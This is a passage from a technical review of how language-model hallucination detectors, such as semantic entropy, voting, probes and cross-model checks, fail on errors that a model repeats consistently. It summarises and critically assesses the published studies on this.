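| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu-3) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu-3) | Then DPO and further training | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Qwen comparison is strong evidence that tuning reduces variety, because the single-cluster count rose from 2 questions to 57. The evidence about individual stages is weaker. Liu identifies DPO as the main cause of single-cluster answers, but the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is only five questions. The average number of clusters fell by about as much during supervised fine-tuning (0.65) as during DPO (0.62). Qwen's developers did not release a version from between the two stages, so nobody can say which one caused the much larger change in that model. Tulu-3's result shows that preference tuning need not cause much collapse on these questions.

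### Why word probabilities keep a weak signal

On single-cluster questions, right and wrong answers all tie at a semantic entropy of 0, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The probabilities of individual tokens can still differ between these questions. Suppose a model chooses between two words, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on one question and 0.90 and 0.10 on another. On either question, all ten samples could easily contain the same word, but the entropy of the choice is 0.06 on the first and 0.33 on the second. Liu averaged this token entropy over a single greedy answer and got an AUROC of 0.603 on the single-cluster questions. In the Mistral-7B series, tuning reduced the average token entropy from 1.175 to 0.776, so about two thirds remained.

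An AUROC of 0.603 is still not far above guessing. This may be partly because token entropy also rises when a model splits probability between two phrasings of the same claim. The labels were imperfect too. A small Llama model judged which answers were correct, and its labels matched those based on the benchmark's reference answers in 77% of the cases Liu checked. Computing token entropy also requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

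### How far the single-cluster rate depends on the method

The rate varies greatly with the definition of a cluster. For Qwen3-14B on the 200 questions, clustering by wording gave 28.5%, while clustering by entailment, the approach used for semantic entropy, gave 6% to 9%. Liu argues that entailment is too strict, because two answers that agree on the main point can differ in their details. Clustering by embeddings may be too lenient. On 50 questions answered by the tuned Mistral-7B, two embedding models gave rates of 78% and 92%, while clustering by wording gave 1.0% on the full set of 200. The two embedding models' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated, so they are of little use for identifying which questions have lost variety.

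Liu's paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the similarity threshold. In the main text, the single-cluster rate rises as the threshold gets stricter, but in the appendix it falls. The rate should fall, because a stricter threshold can split clusters but never merge them.

Answer length also matters. When Liu raised the answer limit for Qwen3-14B from 40 tokens to 100 and then 200, the rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 10% and then 8%. Longer answers leave more room for real disagreement, but also for differences in wording and detail that don't affect the main point.

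Liu tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all in compressed form, on short answers to questions about misconceptions. The 40% figure describes that setup, not language models in general, and Liu notes that the result remains unconfirmed for large commercial models.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing without clustering any answers. Their branching factor is the effective number of choices that a model has at each token:

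B = e^(H/N)

H is the entropy of the model's whole output for a prompt, and N is the length of the output in tokens. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor, B, of 2. Small differences in B have a large effect because the effective number of different outputs is B^N. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 3 allows about 3.5 billion outputs, while 1.2 allows about 38.

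The researchers estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt, mainly for Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. Tuning typically reduced it by a factor of two to five. The reduction was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. This helps explain why sampler settings have less effect on tuned models. On science and mathematics questions, loosening the temperature and top-p settings lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model from 78.0% to 63.5%. The tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

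The branching factor usually falls further in both base and tuned models as an answer gets longer, because each new token limits what can plausibly follow. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had even lower branching factors than ordinary tuned models. Their final answers come after a long text that has already narrowed the options.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a few words are enough to narrow a base model's output. The 70-billion-parameter base model wrote most of each answer, but a smaller tuned model supplied a word wherever the base model gave no word a high probability. The branching factor dropped after these insertions, most of which came early in the answer. The researchers infer that the base model could already produce answers with few likely continuations, and that tuning steers it toward them.

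Their stage-by-stage results differ from Liu's. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output, and that some models' output is too varied. The effect of each stage seems to depend on the model, the training data and the task. The measures also differ, since the branching factor counts two phrasings of one claim as separate outputs, while semantic clustering should group them together.

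### Low variety when the model knows the answer

A model that always answered every question correctly would have a single-cluster rate of 100%. Yang and colleagues note that a low branching factor may be desirable for arithmetic and factual questions. In one of Liu's single-cluster examples, all ten samples correctly said that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body when eaten. Liu advises against relying on agreement between samples when the single-cluster rate is above 5%, but that rule would also reject a model that was always right. The rate is the share of questions on which agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and only an answer key can show how many of the repeated answers are wrong.

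Training may recover some of the lost variety. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. Afterwards, samples varied more in wording on all questions, but they varied in meaning mainly when the model was wrong. For Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to 0.807, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.732 to 0.805, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.803, so the varied wording probably didn't cause most of that gain.

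## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Researchers have used answer keys to count how often a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. They have also tested whether signals other than agreement between samples, such as token probabilities or the model's internal states, can reveal these errors.

### How common repeated errors are

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models on questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if the greedy answer and all 15 samples meant the same thing. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly with size.

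The number of repeated errors can stay level as models grow even if the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some errors that a smaller one always made, but settle on one wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's samples differed. Tan and colleagues report totals, so their results don't show whether this happened. They suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes of repeated errors, but leave the question open.

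The share of errors that a consistency check misses depends heavily on the task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports how often all the samples fell into one semantic cluster when the answer was wrong. Across seven datasets, the figure ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

Agreement can mislead even when a few samples differ. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in batches of 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer in 77% of GPT-4.1's batches. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement batches and in 52% of all batches, so it was only slightly more likely to be right when agreement was high.

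GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, was about as accurate on the same questions, but its samples agreed less often. Its agreement was also more strongly correlated with correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4.1. The people on the course wrote their own prompts and didn't record which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and fixed versions from April 2025. Both models were right 48% of the time, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often. The repeat was too small to confirm the difference in correlation.

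### How much each detector loses

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on two sets of answers. All the wrong answers in one set were self-consistent errors, and all those in the other were inconsistent errors. The sets had equal numbers of wrong answers. Besides semantic entropy, the researchers tested these detectors:

- **Token probability** is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
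- **P(True)** is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.
- **A probe** is a small neural network that learns to predict errors from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text.

The table gives the average AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets, with the range in brackets:

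| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
| Token probability | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| P(True) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) |

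Semantic entropy's collapse follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors. An error counted as self-consistent only if all its samples fell into one cluster, so its entropy should be 0, the lowest possible score. No right answer can score lower, and a right answer with an entropy of 0 ties with the error. If a share u of the right answers has an entropy of 0, then

AUROC = 0.5 × u + 0 × (1 − u) = u/2

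The formula's result can't exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46, for example, would mean that 92% of the right answers were also unanimous. The formula is only approximate here because the detector used ten samples while the selection used 15. Two of the eight measured values were slightly above 0.5. The selection also helps semantic entropy on inconsistent errors, since the samples for those errors must differ in meaning.

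The other detectors' losses are more informative, because the selection didn't use their scores. Detection by token probability fell from 0.75 to 0.56, close to guessing. This fits the idea that a model usually assigns a high probability to an answer it always gives. Probes lost less, and even those trained on the other question set stayed well above guessing. Hidden states therefore contain some information about errors that sampling can't reveal. But a user needs access to the model's internals to read them, and labelled answers to train the probe. Adding a second model's hidden states improved the probes further.

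Token probabilities were somewhat better at identifying wrong answers in *From Tokens to Semantics*. Among questions whose samples all fell into one cluster, an uncertainty score based on these probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers scored lower than the median right answer.

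### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that a model can also be confidently wrong about something it can answer correctly. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put a different introduction before each question. In one version, the user wrote like a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

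In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to a wider range of ordinary prompts. They treated a question as known if the model's greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 were all correct. Even a request for accuracy could lead to an error. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

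With the new prompts, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the wrong answers to known questions were confident. Multiplying the error rate by the confident share for realistic prompts suggests that the models gave confident wrong answers to at most about 5% of the known questions.

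Some confident errors are inevitable with this method, because the certainty scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under different prompts. They used Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and measured certainty by semantic entropy. They then compared the groups of confident errors from pairs of prompt types. On average, 13% to 27% of the errors in either group appeared in both, compared with 4% to 10% for same-sized groups of errors chosen at random. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the confident errors, although most of them depended on the prompt.

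Many of these errors would pass a consistency check. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B was certain of 22.8% of its errors on known TriviaQA questions and 31.2% on Natural Questions. Tuning also made token probabilities less useful as a warning. In the earlier experiments, about 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and after tuning about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more confident.

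Reasoning before answering may prevent some of these failures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models trained to write out their thinking first on questions that each require a single fact. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but fewer than 20% of those it had not encoded.

### Which detectors miss which errors

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the model gives the words of its answer a high probability. Chauhan uses the resulting table to predict which of three types of detector can find each error. The three types are consistency checks, which compare samples; probability scores, which use the model's token probabilities; and judges, which are language models that rate whether the answer is correct.

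| | Samples differ | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | **Drift:** consistency checks and judges | **Entrenched:** only a judge trained independently |
| Low token probability | **Confabulation:** all three types | **Knotted:** probability scores and judges |

An entrenched error is consistent and confident, so detectors that measure consistency or token probability miss it. A judge may catch it, unless the judge learned the same misconception. A knotted error is also consistent, but its token probability is low, so a detector that measures token probability can catch it.

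Chauhan tested this scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four datasets and five samples per question at a temperature of 1. The best detectors of each type did much worse on TriviaQA for the two stronger models:

| Best AUROC on TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Probability score | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
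| Judge | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Chauhan attributes the decline to a shift towards entrenched errors, consistent with the trend Tan and colleagues found. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, since they make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a model makes few real ones.

Judges provided a partly independent test, because Chauhan didn't use them to assign errors to the four groups. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, the consistency check and the judge disagreed about some of Llama-3-8B's errors, and 72% of those disagreements involved entrenched or knotted errors, which consistency checks should miss. The pattern was less clear on TriviaQA, where 40% of the disagreements involved confabulations, which both detectors should be able to find.

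Entrenched errors can arise even on obscure topics. Many PopQA questions follow a template, such as asking for a person's occupation. When GPT-4o or Gemini was asked about an unfamiliar name, it sometimes gave a common answer for that template, such as "politician", and repeated it confidently. Chauhan placed about 30% of these two models' answers about rare subjects in the entrenched group. That group also includes right answers, which are often consistent and confident too, so the 30% isn't an error rate.

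### Questions with no answer

All the detectors in Chauhan's study did poorly on 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. The correct response is to say the question can't be answered, but the three models confidently fabricated answers 88% to 93% of the time. The best AUROC for any type of detector was between 0.48 and 0.59. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 detectors scored below 0.5. The worst was P(True), whose AUROC was 0.33, compared with 0.68 on TriviaQA. Given one fabrication and one appropriate response, it rated the fabrication as more likely to be true about two times in three.

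Chauhan argues that detectors based on a model's output must fail in this situation, because the samples agree, the token probabilities are high and the judge lacks the relevant knowledge too. The argument is weaker for judges, because detecting that a question has no answer doesn't require that knowledge. A better judge might therefore catch these fabrications. The estimates are also imprecise, since each model gave only 36 to 60 appropriate responses.

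Llama-3-8B's hidden states contained a weak signal that its output did not. Chauhan trained probes on TriviaQA answers and tested them on the unanswerable questions. A probe on the final layer had an AUROC of 0.43, but one on layer 8 of the model's 32 reached 0.63. Of the four layers tested, only layer 8 still differed significantly from chance after correcting for multiple tests. Chauhan recommends screening out unanswerable questions before scoring answers.

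### Whether detectors measure truth or consistency

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question often changes a model's answer, although it shouldn't. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a medical question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B chose different drugs when the researchers shuffled the options. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, although it has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was also an option.

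The researchers call this sensitivity "prompt multiplicity", meaning that different layouts of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks, using shuffled options, shuffled examples or automatic paraphrases. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama-2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time under every layout, but its answers to 61% of the questions changed with the layout. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate, but its answers changed on only 31% of the questions.

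They then called a question prompt-agnostic if two randomly chosen layouts had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. For example, if nine layouts out of ten lead to answer A and one leads to B, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so the question qualifies. If the split is eight to two, the chance is 68% and the question doesn't qualify. By this standard, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as one would expect from a benchmark of common misconceptions. Errors on Med-HALT were much more often unstable, which suggests guessing.

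Ganesh and colleagues used this distinction to test four detectors, including one based on the method of Manakul and colleagues, on three benchmarks. For each of the 16 models, they compared a detector's average scores for right and wrong answers, and its average scores for stable and unstable answers. The scores of right and wrong answers differed significantly in six of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, while those of stable and unstable answers differed in 11. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors distinguished stable answers from unstable ones, but none distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

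The researchers conclude that detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. The results support a somewhat weaker claim, because half the tests for correctness also found a difference. These tests compared averages, so they don't show how well a detector would classify individual answers. The detectors were also fairly simple, and the models were from 2021 to 2024. Even so, the contrast between benchmarks shows why a detector can look useful on one set of questions and fail on another.

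### Reasoning models and the remaining value of voting

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. It is hard to isolate the effect of this step by comparing different models, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided the problem by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which a user can switch reasoning on or off. He drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched:

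C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples for a question, and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give 12 and the other two give 15, then C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. If all six give 12, C is 1.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on competition mathematics and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the questions they got wrong were different and probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model produced at least two wrong samples both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still raised C in all nine combinations with enough questions to compare.

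Reasoning models made fewer errors, but their errors were more concentrated, which should make voting less useful. On average, reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the mathematics benchmark, a vote over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. The reasoning models had much less room to improve because they started at about 95% or 96%. Both groups gained about 25% of the possible improvement. On the other four benchmarks, voting gained 16% of the possible improvement for reasoning models and 9% for models without reasoning.

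Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, even though their errors are more alike. Althoubi tested seven methods that give confident samples extra weight, using eight models and five benchmarks. None significantly outperformed a simple majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. In Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the final answer, a measure of confidence, was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on.

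Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that voting has become wasteful for strong models. Instead of counting votes, Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer from up to 20 samples. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. On competition mathematics, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6% but took about 15 times as much computation.

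Loo considers that gain too small to justify the expense, which is reasonable for routine questions. But the gain amounts to removing four fifths of the remaining errors, which could justify the expense when a mistake would be serious. Flash-Lite's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo takes this as evidence that extra samples add noise, but with so few questions, the fall could also be due to chance.

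These results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The largest models in the counts of self-consistent errors have 72 billion parameters and date from 2024, and the largest in the tests of confident errors on known questions have 27 billion. Ding included the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in a small exploratory check, and again found high agreement on wrong answers in the most capable model. Newer models make fewer errors overall, but these studies don't show what share of the remaining errors they repeat in every sample.

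## Rephrasing the question and asking other models

A consistency check takes all its samples from one model and one prompt, but a user can vary either. Rewording the question can expose an error that depends on the wording, and asking a second model can expose an error specific to the first. Neither step checks the answer against an outside source, so an error that survives both looks the same as a correct answer. How often this happens depends on how similar different models' errors are.

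### Rewording the question

In their 2023 paper on SAC3, Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. The model said no in every sample, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it, and once that 7 and 19 do. In fact, 3691 is prime. When the researchers asked whether the only factors of 3691 are 1 and itself, the same model correctly said yes. They call a mistake like this a question-level error, and use the term model-level error for one that some models make and others avoid.

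SAC3 (semantic-aware cross-check consistency) looks for both:

1. Ask a language model for ten rewordings of the question, and discard any that it judges to have a different meaning.
2. Have the tested model answer each rewording once.
3. Have a second model, called the verifier, answer the original question and the rewordings.
4. Compare each new question and answer with the original question and answer. Count 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't, then average.

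Comparing answers to rephrased questions has to include the questions themselves, because the right answer can change with the wording. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?"

The final score is

Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_Q is the tested model's average over the rewordings. Z_M is the verifier's average for the original question, and Z_QM is its average for the rewordings. λ is the weight on the verifier's averages, which the researchers normally set to 1.

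They tested GPT-3.5 with two small open models as verifiers. The table gives the AUROC on four sets of questions, using the better verifier, Guanaco-33B. They did not report AUROC for the verifier on the first two sets.

| Check | Prime numbers | US senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, original question | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Ten rewordings | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
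| Verifier only | – | – | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewordings and verifier | – | – | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores overstate how well rewording detects errors. Every number in the first set was prime, and the researchers wrote the wrong answer, "no", themselves. A model that answered yes to every rewording would therefore expose every error, even if it couldn't identify primes. The senator questions have the same weakness, since the right answer was always no. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 produced the wrong answers and the researchers labelled them by hand. Rewording raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both, and these gains are a better measure of its value. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

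A verifier helped only when it could answer the question. In a test that contained only wrong answers, adding Guanaco-33B raised the share of errors caught from 93.2% to 99.4% on prime numbers but lowered it from 97.0% to 85.6% on senators. Both verifiers had refused to answer many of the senator questions.

Rewording a question should help most with errors that appear under some prompts but not others. Simhi and colleagues found that most confident errors on questions a model could answer were of this type. Rewording should help less with common misconceptions, because Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same when the prompt's layout changed.

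### Consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain

A better formula for scoring agreement might also catch more errors without a second model. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how much better such a formula could do. They drew ten samples per question and used a small model to score how strongly each sample entails each of the others. Semantic entropy and similar methods combine these scores into a single number. The researchers trained a neural network on labelled examples to find the best way to combine them, and treated its AUROC as the ceiling for such methods.

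The best existing method came close to that ceiling for three models and two sets of questions. The ceiling is an estimate, and a different network might have found more information in the table. It also doesn't apply to methods that use other information, such as hidden states. But the result suggests that new ways of counting agreement among the same samples will add little.

Samples from a second model raised the ceiling, even when that model was weaker than the first. A simple weighted average came close to the new ceiling:

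D = (1 − λ)D_self + λD_cross

D_self is 1 minus the average entailment score among the first model's samples, so it is 0 when every sample fully entails the others. D_cross is calculated the same way, but compares the first model's samples with the second model's.

The second model can be expensive. If it has 70 billion parameters and the first has 7 billion, drawing the same number of samples from it adds ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues therefore proposed consulting it only for answers in a middle range:

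- If D_self is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
- If D_self is above an upper threshold, reject the answer.
- Otherwise, draw samples from the second model and decide by D_cross.

A self-consistent error has a D_self close to 0, so this rule normally accepts it without consulting the second model. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 80 of the 200 errors were unanimous. A rule that consults a second model only when the samples disagree would accept all 80, however good that model is.

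The thresholds can be set to send more answers to the second model. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gains in AUROC averaged about 0.1 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Keeping 95% of the gain required using Llama-3-70B on 72% to 87% of the questions, so it could be skipped for at most 28%. The AUROC scores cover all errors together, so they don't show how many self-consistent errors the method caught.

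A user who is mainly worried about self-consistent errors needs to consult the second model about the unanimous answers instead. This saves much less, because most answers may be unanimous, as 800 of the 1,000 were in the example.

### Reading a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues used the second model differently. Their cross-model probe doesn't ask it to answer the question. Instead, the second model processes the question together with the first model's answer, and a probe predicts from its hidden states whether the answer is wrong. This takes a single pass through the second model, while methods that compare samples need it to write several answers. A separate probe reads the hidden states of the first model, and the method combines the two predictions:

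score = (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V

Here s_M is the error score from the first model's hidden states and s_V is the score from the second's. Tan and colleagues chose the λ that worked best on a separate set of labelled answers. Averaged over the same four models and two question sets as before, the AUROC rose as follows:

| Probe | Self-consistent errors, one model | Self-consistent errors, two models | Inconsistent errors, one model | Inconsistent errors, two models |
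|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The second model helped more with self-consistent errors than with other errors, although self-consistent errors remained harder to detect. The researchers tried four second models on self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879.

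With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.869 and the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the first model's hidden states. Part of the gain from large verifiers therefore probably comes from their greater knowledge, and not only from making different mistakes. Like the single-model probe, the method needs labelled answers and access to hidden states, but from both models.

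### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Tan and colleagues based their method on the observation that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Larger comparisons seem to contradict this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

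When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

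Models from the same company made more similar errors, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. If they came from the same company, the figure would be only about 2 percentage points higher. Choosing two leading models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors.

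Shared errors also distort grading when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The grader marks a wrong answer as right if its own answer contains the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the models had nothing in common. Some wrong options in a test are usually more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same one more often than by chance. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did on six others. The paper concludes that the models agreed in these cases because the test was flawed.

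### Voting across models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting within and between models makes answers more accurate. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and drew 25 samples per question from each at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. They took 100 questions each from BoolQ (factual), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level). All the questions had two possible answers.

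They compared five voting rules. One was a simple majority, and another took the answer with the highest stated confidence. Two others weighted each vote, one by stated confidence and the other by how popular the model expected the answer to be. The last, the "surprisingly popular" rule, chose the answer that got more votes than the voters predicted.

The surprisingly popular rule is meant for questions on which an informed minority expects to be outvoted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say "yes" and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% correctly say "no" and expect 80% to say "yes". On average, people predict that 92% will say "yes", but only 80% do. "No" gets 20% instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no".

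No rule consistently beat a single sample. The table compares the average accuracy of one sample with that of a majority vote over 25 samples from the same model, at a temperature of 1:

| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, vote | Future events, one sample | Future events, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 49.3% | 45.4% |
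| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

With only 100 questions per set, the 95% confidence interval for each vote's accuracy extends 7 to 10 percentage points either way, so the study can't rule out gains of a few points. Results for the 35 expert-level questions are even less precise. Single samples on these questions were right only 10% to 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so most votes gave the wrong answer.

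Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of the 1,575 combinations of model and question, and in only 1.5% of the Com2Sense cases. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-OSS-20B's results on Com2Sense, where single samples were right 62.5% of the time but the vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. Both figures could be correct only if the votes were close on many questions, and close votes should often change with the temperature. The Com2Sense results are therefore weak evidence that voting reduces accuracy.

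Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so errors can't scatter. In that respect they are the least favourable setting for voting, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. Wang and colleagues' gains on mathematics problems came from counting votes alone. Scattered errors therefore explain those gains better than programs that can check the answers, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues credit for the success of voting in mathematics.

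The paper gives conflicting results for the surprisingly popular rule. The main text reports that the rule's signal favored wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and that choosing the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. An appendix claims large gains from the rule on the same questions. The results for individual models support the main text, since the rule was right on 8% to 29% of these questions, about the same as a majority vote.

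To test whether models agree only because they share knowledge, the researchers showed them 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for a model's general preference for one letter, so these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways. Shared knowledge therefore can't explain all the agreement between models, but the experiment doesn't show how much other similarities contribute to errors on real questions.

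The paper's earlier abstract said that more sampling can't make answers more truthful when there is no way to check them, but the summary of the 2026 ICML version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, says only that it usually doesn't. The summary also suggests treating agreement as a possible warning sign that a question needs further checking.

### Panels of judges

Developers often use several language models to judge other models' answers, expecting a panel to be more reliable than any one member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and their most common label counted as correct.

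On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. On three other sets, the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

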